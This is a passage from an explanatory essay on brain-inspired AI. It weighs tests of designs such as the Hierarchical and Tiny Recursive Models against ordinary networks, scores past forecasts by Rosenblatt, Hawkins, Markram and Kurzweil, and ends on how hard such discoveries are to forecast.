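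Even if Marblestone is right, engineers may find little to copy. The general idea has been public since 2016, and most of evolution's signals probably concern things like spiders, faces, friends and mates. The valuable ones would help people learn subjects their ancestors never encountered, such as algebra. A desire to learn from experts is a plausible example, but a developer can get much of the same benefit by giving a model good textbooks.

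## What happens when brain-inspired designs are tested against ordinary ones?

Most tests so far have covered one biological idea at a time, such as artificial dendrites or a substitute for backpropagation, but some groups have built whole systems on ideas from the brain. If such a system beats a famous AI model at some task but also differs from it in many other ways, the result doesn't show that the biology was responsible, though news coverage tends to credit it.

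### What a fair test needs

The brain-inspired design and the ordinary one should get the same training data and amount of computation. Giving them the same number of weights isn't enough, because a network can use its weights more than once. *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1* (Neri, Gaeta and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a network with equal numbers of weights, but one ran its lower layers 24 times per pass and the other ran them four times. If the first had performed better, the extra computation could have explained it.

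Researchers also have to tune the ordinary design as carefully as the brain-inspired one. Suppose the two designs are equally good, and their scores vary from run to run in a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points. A team that tries 20 settings of its brain-inspired design and reports the best score will beat a single run of the ordinary design by 3.7 points on average.

Researchers should then run an ablation, which means removing the biological part while keeping everything else the same, to see whether the score drops. They should also repeat the comparison at several sizes, since an advantage can vanish with scale. Convolutional networks, for example, lost their advantage over image transformers once the transformers had 300 million pictures to learn from.

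Finally, the task must be easy enough for at least one system to do reasonably well. Neri and colleagues had only one graphics chip, and their networks all failed almost all of the puzzles. They found no consistent benefit from the extra nesting they were testing, but sensibly left the question open.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025 the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), a small puzzle-solving network. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) says three features of the brain inspired the network: brain areas form a hierarchy, the higher areas work more slowly, and feedback connections let the brain refine an answer repeatedly.

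HRM has a fast module L and a slow module H. Each keeps a state, z, which is a list of numbers. For a puzzle x, the fast module updates its state T times, and then the slow module updates once:

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x), repeated T times

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L), once

In the experiments T was 2, and the model gave an answer after two of these cycles. An outer loop then fed both states back in up to 16 times so the model could improve its answer. The functions f_L and f_H are both four-layer transformers, so the parts are ordinary and only their arrangement is inspired by the brain.

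The main test was ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees two or three examples of a transformation and must apply it to a new grid. Wang and colleagues reported 40.3% on the first version, ARC-AGI-1, for a model with 27 million weights, trained on about 1,000 examples. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high had scored 34.5%.

They also compared HRM with the cortex of mice, using a measure of how many independent directions a network's activity varies in:

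participation ratio = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Here λᵢ is the variance in direction i. The result is 10 when ten directions have equal variance and close to 1 when one direction dominates. The slow module scored about 90 and the fast one about 30. That ratio of about 3 is not far from the 2.25 between high and low areas of the mouse cortex, and it appeared only after training. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that this was a correlation. It doesn't show that the hierarchy helps with puzzles.

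### What produced the scores?

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested HRM on a hidden set. Its paper *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports scores of 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize calls the first score impressive for such a small model but does not consider the second meaningful progress.

The foundation's team then swapped HRM's two modules for an ordinary transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the training procedure the same. The transformer came within about five points of HRM, although nobody had tuned it and it used less computation. With only one pass through the outer loop, the two scored the same.

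The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing two passes instead of one raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using extra passes during training. A model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

The loop was the part of HRM that worked best, and AI already had an equivalent seven years earlier. The Universal Transformer, a design from 2018, had a similar loop and a way of learning when to stop. HRM's loop could still be called brain-inspired, since Wang and colleagues cite the brain's feedback connections.

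HRM also solves the puzzles differently from how a person would. When answering, it receives only the new grid and an identifier for the puzzle, not the worked examples. During training, it learns a long list of numbers for each identifier from that puzzle's examples. Neri and colleagues count 449 million learned numbers in these lists, compared with 27 million in the network itself. When ARC Prize trained HRM on only the examples from the 400 test puzzles, its score fell only from 41% to 31%. So HRM mostly learns a separate rule for each puzzle in advance, and it can't attempt a puzzle whose identifier it hasn't trained on.

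Later ablations supported the same conclusion about the hierarchy. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and gave the fast one eight layers instead of four. This version did as well as the original or slightly better, and ran in 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. Liao and Poggio also worked on MIT's self-assembling learning circuit, so they were hardly hostile to biology.

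Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found that a looped transformer without a hierarchy slightly beat HRM on hard Sudoku puzzles. Networks without such a loop got more than 30 of the 81 cells wrong. The roles of HRM's slow and fast modules also changed with the task. The slow module held the developing solution in Sudoku, but the fast one held most of the route in mazes, which doesn't fit the idea that the slow module plans and the fast one carries out the plan.

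### A simpler model does better

In October 2025 Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung in Montreal, published a stripped-down version called the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, drops the biological justification and treats the two states as a current answer y and some scratch work z. A single two-layer network f updates both:

z ← f(x, y, z), repeated six times

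y ← f(y, z), once

| | HRM | TRM |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 27 million | 7 million |
| ARC-AGI-1, public puzzles | 40.3% | 44.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2, public puzzles | 5.0% | 7.8% |
| Hard mazes | 74.5% | 85.3% |
| Hard Sudoku | 55.0% | 74.7% |

Jolicoeur-Martineau tested individual design choices on a variant without attention, which scored 87.4% on Sudoku. Using separate networks for the two states, as HRM does, lowered the score to 82.4%. Splitting the scratch work into several states lowered it to 77.6%.

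HRM's training shortcut lowered the score the most. It sends errors back through only the last step of each module, and Wang and colleagues had defended it partly by arguing that a brain is unlikely to store the full history of its activity. TRM scored 56.5% with the shortcut. Merging the answer and the scratch work into one state lowered the score less, to 71.9%. Keeping them separate does seem to help, perhaps for the same reason that people solving a Sudoku keep their pencil marks separate from their answers.

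TRM won first place in the contest's paper award (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026), but it has some of HRM's limits. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) found that TRM scored 40% when its answer was chosen by a vote across 1,000 altered copies of each puzzle, 29.25% with a single attempt, and zero when they replaced the puzzle's identifier. TRM already scored 38.25% after its first round of refinement, so later rounds added little.

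*Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025) reports a score of 6.67% on hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles within the contest's computing limits. By December 2025, the best commercial model had scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-6 Astra has since almost completely solved ARC-AGI-3. Repetition made tiny networks surprisingly good at these puzzles, but general-purpose models did much better with far more computation.

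### Learning from little data

The BabyLM contest takes care of one part of a fair test by setting the same limit on training words for every entrant in a track. The first contest, in 2023, drew more than 30 entries. Many used a curriculum that began with simple text, much as parents begin with simple speech. The organisers reported that these attempts were largely unsuccessful, though a few brought modest gains.

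The winner, from the University of Oslo, was a version of BERT in which each layer learns how much to draw from every earlier layer. After training on 100 million words, it had a higher average score in the contest than Llama 2, which had trained on two trillion tokens. The average weighted grammar heavily, so the Oslo model was not better overall, but the result shows that an ordinary network can learn a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters.

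In 2024 an Oslo team won again by training one model both to fill in blanks and to predict the next token. This mildly supports Marblestone's idea that predicting in several directions helps, although both methods were already standard. No entry that learned from pictures as well as text beat the organisers' baselines. The organisers also found that entries that used more computation tended to do better, and in 2025 they limited training to ten passes through the data. Children don't hear the same sentences hundreds of times, so a model that improves through such repetition isn't learning as a child does.

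An older attempt had more success with little training data. In 2017 the Californian company Vicarious published the Recursive Cortical Network, which read CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites used to keep out bots. The network represented outlines and surfaces separately, and used sideways connections to keep neighbouring pieces of an outline consistent. Both ideas came from research on the visual cortex. It solved 66.6% of Google's reCAPTCHAs after training on a few clean examples of each letter.

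Vicarious compared its network with a convolutional network trained on about 2.3 million images. The convolutional network read 89.9% of its test images, but only 38.4% when the researchers widened the gaps between letters by 15%. The Vicarious network handled the wider gaps well and needed less training data, but its designers had built in a good deal of knowledge about shapes. The method never spread to most other kinds of vision, and ordinary networks became robust by training on much more varied data. By the time Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022, the company was working mainly on robots.

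### Monty and the Continuous Thought Machine

The Thousand Brains Project, founded by the inventor Jeff Hawkins, bases its system Monty on a theory that each of the cortex's repeating columns learns complete models of objects by tracking how its input changes as the sensor moves. In this theory, the columns then vote on what they are sensing. In a 2025 study, Monty learned 77 simulated household objects from 14 angles each. It learned them one after another with little forgetting, while a vision transformer trained in the same order forgot much more.

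Monty avoids forgetting because it stores a separate three-dimensional map of each object, so learning a hammer can't overwrite its map of a mug. An ordinary program that stored a scan of every object and looked for the closest match would avoid forgetting for the same reason. Testing Monty against such a program would be more informative than testing it against a vision transformer, because if Monty did better, that would show that its columns and their voting add something.

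Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, published its Continuous Thought Machine in May 2025. Each unit has its own small network for processing the recent history of its inputs, and the system represents information in the pattern of which units rise and fall in activity together. After training on 39 × 39 mazes, it could solve 99 × 99 mazes when the researchers applied it repeatedly. It did far better at mazes than a type of recurrent network invented in the 1990s.

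Sakana's Continuous Thought Machine classified 72.5% of ImageNet images correctly, using a standard convolutional network to supply the visual features. A network of that kind usually reaches about 78% alone. Sakana was not trying to set a record, and the maze result is more interesting. But after HRM, the obvious comparison for mazes is a looped transformer with the same computing budget.

### Is a fly's wiring ten times more efficient?

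In June 2026, InternetUA published *ChatGPT може стати застарілим*, an article about Flourish, a start-up looking for the brain's core algorithm. It reported that a fruit fly's biological network had proved ten times more efficient than the transformer, but named no study.

The likely source is *Biological Processing Units*, by Yu, Qin and colleagues (2025). They turned the connectome of a fruit-fly larva, about 3,000 neurons, into a network with fixed connections. They combined it with a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between items, and trained the combination on 10,000 chess games. It chose the right move 60% of the time, "nearly 10x better than any size transformer".

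If this is the source, the claim's meaning changed as it was repeated, because the factor of ten compares accuracy after training on little data, not energy use. Transformers do badly with so few games partly because they have to learn how the squares of the board relate to one another, which can be built into a graph network. Google DeepMind's transformers learned to play at grandmaster level from the full ChessBench collection of ten million games. One could test what the fly's wiring contributes by keeping the graph network and randomly rewiring the fly's connections.

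Yu and colleagues also reported that another version, with about two million parameters, reached 91.7% accuracy and beat a transformer with nine million. But that version searched six moves deep before choosing, which would help almost any chess program.

Saving weights also doesn't always save computation. *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026) describes compact image networks based on the fly's visual system. They needed more operations than ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, because they reuse their connections many times.

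### Do spikes save energy or add abilities?

Brains save energy partly because their neurons are often inactive. Fellous and colleagues list sparse, event-driven computation, in which a unit works only when something happens, among the principles AI should adopt. If 69% of a network's signals are zero and the chip can skip them, it performs only 31% of the operations.

In September 2025, the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain, a language model with seven billion weights. Its developers reported that it began responding to an input of four million tokens more than 100 times faster than a standard model.

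Most of that speed comes from a different kind of attention, not from spikes. Standard attention would need about eight trillion comparisons for an input of that length. A layer that keeps a running summary of fixed size needs four million updates, and other developers use such layers without spikes. The model ran on ordinary graphics chips, so the energy savings from its spikes are estimates for hardware that could skip calculations involving zeros.

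SpikingBrain didn't learn language from scratch either. Its developers converted Qwen2.5, an ordinary model from Alibaba, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. The converted model kept roughly 90% of the original's performance. This is good evidence that a spiking model can retain most of what an ordinary model has learned, but not that spikes make a model more capable.

Intel's Loihi chips are built to skip inactive units. In a 2021 review, Intel's researchers found that conventional feedforward networks gained little or nothing from the chip, while some networks designed around spikes and feedback used orders of magnitude less energy on certain problems. In a preliminary 2025 test, a language model with 370 million weights running on Loihi 2 produced text up to three times as fast as transformers running on a small graphics chip, using half the energy.

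These chips are still far from the brain's efficiency. Hala Point, a machine that Intel built from 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in 2024, simulates up to 1.15 billion simple neurons on at most 2,600 watts. That is about 10,000 times as much power per neuron as a human brain uses, though it can run them up to 20 times faster.

Efficient hardware may matter most in small robots. In 2024 researchers in Delft flew a drone with a spiking network on a Loihi chip. Running the network added 7 to 12 milliwatts to the chip's idle power of just under a watt. The chip saved power, but the same network would fly the drone just as well on a larger computer.

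### Could small tests miss a real trick?

When researchers have isolated the biological part of a system, it has usually contributed little or resembled something AI already had. The gains came mostly from repetition, built-in knowledge, restricted wiring or attention that takes less compute. The energy savings are more promising, but they depend on special hardware.

Supporters of NeuroAI can reply that these experiments were too small. Fellous and colleagues point out that nearly all the industry's investment goes to transformers running on conventional chips, so the alternatives have had far less chance to succeed. A principle that helps only at large scale would look like a failure in a university laboratory.

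This is mathematically possible. Let C be the computation used, as a multiple of the smallest test, and suppose errors fall like this:

ordinary design: error = C^−0.05

brain-inspired design: error = 1.2 × C^−0.06

The brain-inspired design starts out 20% worse. It catches up only with about 83 million times as much computation, because 83 million raised to the power 0.01 is about 1.2. A laboratory that ran only the smallest test would therefore reject a design that does better beyond that point.

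But the laboratory could also measure the trend. With 1,000 times as much computation as the smallest test, the disadvantage would shrink from 20% to 12%, which careful repeated runs could detect. The trend might not continue for another factor of 80,000, but it would be a good reason to pay for a larger test. Most papers on brain-inspired systems report only one or two sizes, too few to show such a trend.

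The reply also fits some proposed tricks better than others. If a new learning rule needed less data at every network size, a small, cheap experiment should reveal it. But the advantage might appear only when a very large network learns from very little data, as Gwern suspects of the brain, and few groups outside the largest companies could afford to test that.

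## How have predictions about brain-inspired AI turned out?

Funders can rarely wait for the large tests that would settle whether a brain-inspired design works, so they often rely on its supporters' predictions. People have made such predictions since 1958, and many are now old enough to check. A forecast can be right about an ability but wrong about when it will arrive or how engineers will achieve it.

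### What the Navy, the press and Rosenblatt said

On 7 July 1958 the US Navy, which funded Rosenblatt's research, showed reporters a perceptron, a program running on the Weather Bureau's $2 million IBM computer. After about 50 trials, the program learned to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

According to the next day's *New York Times*, the Navy expected this to grow into a computer that could walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious. Its actual plan was to spend about a year and $100,000 building a perceptron that could read and write. The article also included an unattributed prediction that later perceptrons would recognise people and instantly translate speech.

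Journalists wrote the headlines. Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning* quotes one from the following Sunday, "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". Rosenblatt later complained that the press had behaved like "a pack of happy bloodhounds".

Frank Rosenblatt encouraged high expectations for the perceptron. He told reporters that it would be the first machine to think as the human brain does, and that conscious brains could in principle be built on an assembly line. In an interview reprinted in a book from punctum books, he named love, hope and despair when asked what the perceptron could not do. His scientific aims were narrower. In a 1958 paper he wrote that he wanted to understand how higher organisms recognise, generalise, remember and think, and his 1962 book describes the perceptron as primarily a model of the brain and secondarily an invention.

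The Navy got its machine in 1960, about a year late. It had 400 light sensors and could learn to recognise letters. In film from the mid-1960s, a researcher trains it to tell men from women, and it classifies George Harrison of the Beatles as a woman because of his hair. Face recognition and speech translation became everyday products in the 2010s, both using neural networks. The anonymous forecast was right about the abilities and roughly right about the method, but it took more than fifty years to come true.

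### Minsky and Papert's opposite mistake

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert considered whether networks with many layers would escape the limits they had proved for simpler ones. Their "intuitive judgment" was "that the extension is sterile", but they called confirming or rejecting this judgment an important problem. They also allowed that someone might find a powerful theorem for many layers, like the one guaranteeing that Rosenblatt's learning rule finds suitable weights if they exist.

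Nobody has found such a guarantee for the networks engineers use. Backpropagation can in theory settle on a poor set of weights, but large networks usually end up with good ones. Minsky and Papert were right to doubt that the guarantee would carry over, but they underestimated how much would work without it. Only a year after their book, Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student studying rounding errors, described the calculation behind backpropagation in his master's thesis.

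Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. He argues that evidence alone never settles a scientific dispute, and that once a dispute is settled, the losing side finds it increasingly hard to make its views sound plausible. Even if the first claim is wrong, the second implies that how a prediction scores can depend on when it is judged. Rosenblatt's prediction looked like a famous failure in 1975, but by 2015 Minsky and Papert's looked like the failure instead.

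### Hawkins and Numenta

Jeff Hawkins, who created the PalmPilot, published *On Intelligence* with Sandra Blakeslee in 2004. He argued that the cortex is a memory that constantly predicts what it will sense next, and that machines built on this principle would be truly intelligent. He thought the AI and neural networks of the time were on the wrong track. An appendix lists 11 testable predictions about the brain, including that cells in every area of the cortex, even the areas that first receive signals from the senses, would become active in anticipation of an event. Experimenters have since found such activity in the primary visual cortex of mice.

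His forecast about machines has done less well. In 2005 he founded the company Numenta with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. Its main design, Hierarchical Temporal Memory, was of some use for spotting unusual patterns in data streams, such as server load, but never became a serious rival to deep learning. By 2023 Numenta was selling software that ran ordinary language models more efficiently. Hawkins's research on the cortex continues in the Thousand Brains Project, which built Monty.

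He was right that prediction is a powerful way to learn. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, but their developers took this idea from decades of work on the statistics of language, not from studies of the cortex. In 2017 he argued that machines would not become intelligent without three features of the brain: learning by growing new connections, representing things with a few active cells out of many, and learning through movement. Language models have since solved research problems in mathematics largely without these features.

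### Markram's simulated brain

Henry Markram, the neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project, told the TED conference in Oxford in July 2009 that building a human brain was possible within ten years.

Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes how Henry Markram founded the Human Brain Project, which the European Union launched in 2013. He again promised a simulation of the human brain, saying the project could produce one at the level of cells within a decade. In 2015 his team published a simulation of about 31,000 neurons from the cortex of a young rat. A human brain has 2.8 million times as many neurons.

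The project had trouble almost at once. In 2014 its three leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a protest letter, and in 2015 the project's board replaced the leadership. The project had been due to receive €1 billion but got €607 million, including €406 million from the EU.

The Human Brain Project ended in 2023 without simulating a whole human brain. Its scientists produced an atlas of about 200 brain regions and a detailed map of part of the hippocampus, with some 5 million neurons and 40 billion synapses. They also began a trial with 356 patients in 11 French hospitals to test whether personalised brain models can help surgeons locate the source of epileptic seizures. This work is useful for medicine and neuroscience, but the physicist Fred Wolf, who left the project after signing an open letter criticising it, said he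 would have expected a conceptual breakthrough from ten years' work.

MICrONS is a closer test of the search for a biological trick, since a copied brain would not have counted as one. The American intelligence agency IARPA launched the five-year programme in 2016 to map a cubic millimetre of cortex, record its activity and use the findings to make machine learning more like human learning. In 2025 the researchers published the map, which covers about 84,000 neurons and 523 million synapses from a mouse. It is a remarkable achievement in neuroscience, but no widely used AI algorithm has come from it.

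### Kurzweil's right answer by the wrong route

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted that reverse-engineering the brain would produce effective software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s. He also predicted that by 2029 a machine would pass the Turing test, in which judges try to tell a computer from a person through conversation.

In 2010 he supported the first prediction with his own version of the genome argument, estimating that the brain's design compresses to about a million lines of code. Even if he was right about the length, we can't infer from it how long the code will take to discover, because even a short program can require a long search.

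Neuroscientists are nowhere near a working model of a human brain, so the first prediction did not come true. The second looks on track. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, had judges hold five-minute text conversations with a person and a machine at once. When OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was told to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Kurzweil has a formal bet on the question, which requires much longer interviews and remains open until 2029. He may well win it with models whose design drew very little on reverse-engineering the brain.

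### Predictions that deep learning would stall

Other people expected neural networks to get stuck until researchers learned more from the brain. Hinton told Axios in 2017 that he was "deeply suspicious" of backpropagation. Children learn without anyone labelling what they see, and he suspected that machines would have to give up backpropagation to do the same. In 2018, OpenAI and Google released language models that learned from unlabelled text using backpropagation. Hinton later changed his mind about which learning rule was better.

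A commentary in Fortune (2023) argued that AI would have to incorporate newer neuroscience to "push the boundaries of science and knowledge". It proposed modelling AI on a circuit that repeats across the brain. Three years later, Fellous and colleagues, who strongly support NeuroAI, accepted that language models solve open problems in mathematics.

Their own, more careful claim is that scaling alone is unlikely to close the gaps in physical skill, continual learning, and the use of energy and data. This could still prove right. But supporters of this argument used to apply it to language and reasoning too, as Zador did in 2019, and they have dropped those examples as models mastered them.

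| Who and when | Prediction | Due | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Navy, 1958 | A perceptron that reads and writes | 1959 | Recognised letters in 1960 |
| *New York Times*, 1958, no named source | Perceptrons that recognise people and translate speech | None | Came true in the 2010s |
| Minsky and Papert, 1969 | Adding layers to perceptrons will be sterile | None | Wrong |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | A machine passes the Turing test | 2029 | Short versions passed, bet still open |
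| Hawkins, 2004 | Machines built on the cortex's principles will be the intelligent ones | None firm | Not so far |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Models of human intelligence from reverse-engineering | Mid-2020s | Missed |
| Markram, 2009 | A simulated human brain | 2019 | Missed |
| IARPA, 2016 | Better machine learning from a map of cortex | 2021 | Map in 2025, no widely used algorithm |
| Hinton, 2017 | Learning without labels probably needs a replacement for backpropagation | None | Wrong so far |
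| Zador, 2019 | Matching human abilities needs a brain-like structure | None | Wrong for most of language and reasoning |
| Fortune commentary, 2023 | Advancing science needs newer neuroscience | None | Wrong for mathematics |

None of the sceptics gave a deadline, so their forecasts are hard to refute. A sceptic can always say that the predicted limit is still ahead.

### Broad principles and copied details

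Rosenblatt predicted that a brain-inspired network of simple units could learn to perceive by adjusting its connections. He was proved right once engineers had backpropagation and far more computation and data, none of which came from the brain. His 1960 machine had about 4,000 adjustable weights, while the network whose results convinced computer-vision researchers in 2012 had 60 million. Backpropagation came from calculus. Smithsonian magazine recounts that the chips came from the computer games industry and the data from the internet.

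Markram and IARPA relied on biological detail, and so far neither has produced the promised result. Copying detail also makes a trick hard to find. Researchers don't know in advance which details matter, so they have to collect all of them, and a finished map or simulation still doesn't show which ones are essential. Thomas Naselaris, a neuroscientist at the University of Minnesota, told Quanta Magazine that AI researchers are not re-creating human biology but "discovering new routes to intelligence".

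The comparison is a little unfair to the detailed projects. A claim as broad as Rosenblatt's is more likely to come true, since almost any successful learning machine made of simple units would have counted. It also had 54 years to be fulfilled, and the same allowance would give Markram until 2063. Hawkins also bet on a broad principle, prediction, which turned out to be a very good one, but his company gained little from it, evidently because others found an easier way to use it.

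### Which predictions people remember

This list is skewed toward ambitious predictions, because people remember a promise to build a human brain in ten years much better than a promise to improve a filter, and the way research is funded encourages ambitious promises. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the Human Brain Project might not have got its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". If so, its failure to reach that goal is better evidence about grant applications than about whether brain research can help AI.

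Successes also lose the label. In 1960 Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff at Stanford published a learning rule for an artificial neuron they called Adaline. Rosenblatt's rule changes the weights only when the unit gives the wrong answer. Theirs uses the error in the weighted sum itself:

Δwᵢ = η(t − Σwⱼxⱼ)xᵢ

A unit therefore makes a larger correction when its error is larger. Engineers soon found that a unit trained with this rule could cancel echoes on telephone lines. The unit predicts the echo from the outgoing speech, the equipment subtracts the prediction from the incoming signal, and whatever remains is the error. Telephones and modems have used versions of the rule for decades, but hardly anyone counts this as a success for brain-inspired computing.

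Failures are forgotten too. A laboratory that tries a brain-inspired design and gets nowhere usually publishes nothing, and few people notice when a small company drops the idea. We therefore can't estimate from the famous cases what fraction of attempts succeed, but those cases do show that predicted dates for ambitious projects deserve little trust.

### Predictions to score later

Investors and donors have committed more than $2.5 billion to three new programmes. Their forecasts are worth recording now, before anyone knows the results.

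Thomas Reardon, a neuroscientist who helped create Internet Explorer, and Rob Williams, a former Amazon executive, founded Flourish in 2025. Deutscher (2026) reports in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* that the company raised $500 million in June at a $2.5 billion valuation. It plans to equip a laboratory with electron microscopes and study cortical columns, and it expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to put a continuously learning model on consumer devices. Flourish is aiming for power use of 20 to 50 watts and, as of June, had no product, benchmark or finished model, according to i-SCOOP's *Flourish AI* (2026).

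A power target means little unless it also specifies what the AI must be able to do, because a laptop can already run a small language model on 50 watts. Ordinary progress could also meet the target. Flourish says that a server's graphics chip uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain. If engineers halved the energy needed for a given task every year, they would cut it by a factor of 32 in five years without any neuroscience. Flourish therefore has to beat whatever ordinary models can do on the same power in 2031.

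**Flapping Airplanes**, a San Francisco laboratory whose name recalls the argument about birds and aeroplanes, wants to close the data gap. According to *Taking Flight*, a page by its investor Index Ventures, the laboratory believes models could be "orders of magnitude more data-efficient". It started the year with $180 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, according to Harvard Statistics' *Asher Spector Featured in the Wall Street Journal* (2026). In October it raised another $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion.

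The higher valuation doesn't show that the prediction was right. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company still has no product on sale. Its founders now also talk about using each chip more efficiently, and they have been writing their own version of the software that runs Nvidia's processors. Co-founder Asher Spector said that even a 10% gain would be tremendously valuable. That is probably true, but it would be ordinary engineering. The company could succeed commercially without finding any new principle of learning, so its revenue would be a poor test of the original prediction.

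In February 2026 the research institute Astera put Dileep George in charge of its AI work, alongside the neuroscientist Doris Tsao. In *Dileep George joins Astera to lead its neuro-inspired AGI effort*, McCaleb (2026) commits more than $1 billion to the effort over the coming decade. George has worked on brain-inspired AI before. He co-founded Numenta and then Vicarious, whose network learned to read CAPTCHAs from a few examples, and later worked at Google DeepMind. The new programme links brain research directly to AI engineering and, unlike a start-up, doesn't need a product.

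Jed McCaleb, who co-founded Astera, thinks current AI lacks long-range planning with coherent goals, continual learning, learning from a handful of examples, and robust generalisation. His claim about planning already looks doubtful, because ordinary models complete many of METR's day-long software tasks, which require keeping track of a goal for a long time.

In their NeuroAI roadmap, Fellous and colleagues give the most detailed dates for simulating brains. They think a coarse simulation of the mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons and a simulated body, is feasible within five years. A primate brain would follow at ten years and a working human one, including the nerves of the body, at twenty. They warn that five-year forecasts tend to be too optimistic, but say that longer ones tend to be too cautious, citing the Human Genome Project, which finished early. The Human Brain Project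 seems a closer precedent, because researchers haven't agreed what a brain simulation must do to count as finished, whereas genome researchers knew what a finished sequence would look like.

Simulating a large number of neurons will be the easy part. In November 2025, a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated nearly 10 million neurons of mouse cortex on a Japanese supercomputer. A better test than the number of neurons would be whether a simulated mouse can learn something its builders did not put in, such as where the boundary between high and low sounds has moved.

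The roadmap's target for energy is a computer that matches today's large AI clusters on less than a kilowatt, in 10 to 20 years. Compared with a cluster that draws 100 megawatts, this is a 100,000-fold improvement, so efficiency would have to double about every 14 months for 20 years. If chips keep doubling their efficiency about every two years, they will be about 1,000 times more efficient after 20 years. The remaining factor of 100 would have to come from better algorithms or designs, and the brain is a plausible place to look for them.

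| Programme | Prediction | Due | A fair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flourish | A breakthrough towards brain-like AI on 20 to 50 watts | June 2031 | Does more than any ordinary model on the same power |
| Flapping Airplanes | Models orders of magnitude more data-efficient | None given | Matches a 2026 model with 1% of its training text, none of it written by other models |
| Astera | Brain-inspired designs supply abilities that current AI lacks | 2036, when the funding ends | Learns new skills in use, from few examples, better than ordinary models of the time |
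| Fellous and colleagues | Simulated mouse brain | 2031 | Learns an unfamiliar task about as fast as a mouse |
| Fellous and colleagues | Simulated primate brain | 2036 | The same, with a monkey's tasks |
| Fellous and colleagues | AI supercomputer under one kilowatt | 2036 to 2046 | Matches a large 2026 cluster on the same work |
| Fellous and colleagues | Simulated human brain | 2046 | Holds a conversation it did not learn from a language model |

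If one of these programmes succeeds, it will still need an ablation to show that the biology was responsible. Flourish could reach 50 watts by using a better chip, and Flapping Airplanes could reduce the data it needs by choosing its training text more carefully. Kurzweil's record shows that a forecast can come true even when the reasoning behind it is wrong.

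## Why is such a discovery so hard to forecast?

Flourish expects its breakthrough within five years, and Astera has planned for ten. Both are setting timelines for a discovery that nobody can yet describe. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that nobody can scientifically predict new knowledge before having it.

### What Popper's argument rules out

Popper was arguing against theories, such as Marxism, that were supposed to predict the course of history. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that history depends heavily on the growth of knowledge, and that no predictor, human or otherwise, can work out its own future results in advance. He concluded that nobody can predict history scientifically. *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his preface, which says his earlier arguments had shown only that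 this approach was a poor method, whereas the new argument refuted it.

Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the point in *After Virtue* (1981) with someone in the Stone Age who predicts the wheel. Asked by a friend what a wheel is, this person describes the rim, spokes and axle, and so invents it. Similarly, a forecaster who could describe the brain's missing principle precisely enough to build it would already have discovered it.

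People can often specify what a discovery would do, even though Popper's argument rules out predicting its content. "A model trained on 100 million words will write as well as today's best models" is a clear prediction, and people can give it a date and a probability without knowing the method. An insurer similarly estimates how many houses will burn next year without knowing which ones. Mises Wire also objects that Popper's argument leaves room for knowing some things about the future, and Popper accepted that economists can predict what will happen under stated conditions.

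Insurers can estimate how often fires happen because they have records of thousands of them. Popper pointed out that astronomers can predict eclipses because the solar system is isolated and its motions repeat. Science is not isolated and does not repeat itself, so any estimate of how often discoveries happen has to rest on a few events that don't resemble one another much.

### How weak the base rate is

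Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way to estimate a probability from a short record. If something happened in s of the past n years, the chance that it happens next year is

p = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

The added numbers keep the rule from treating anything that hasn't happened yet as impossible. McCulloch and Pitts published their artificial neuron in 1943, 83 years ago. The table shows the yearly chance, p, that the rule gives for different counts of later discoveries about the brain that gave AI new abilities. The last column shows the chance over ten years, 1 − (1 − p)¹⁰, assuming the yearly chance stays the same.

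| Discoveries since 1943 | Chance each year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.2% | 11% |
| Two | 3.5% | 30% |
| Four | 5.9% | 45% |

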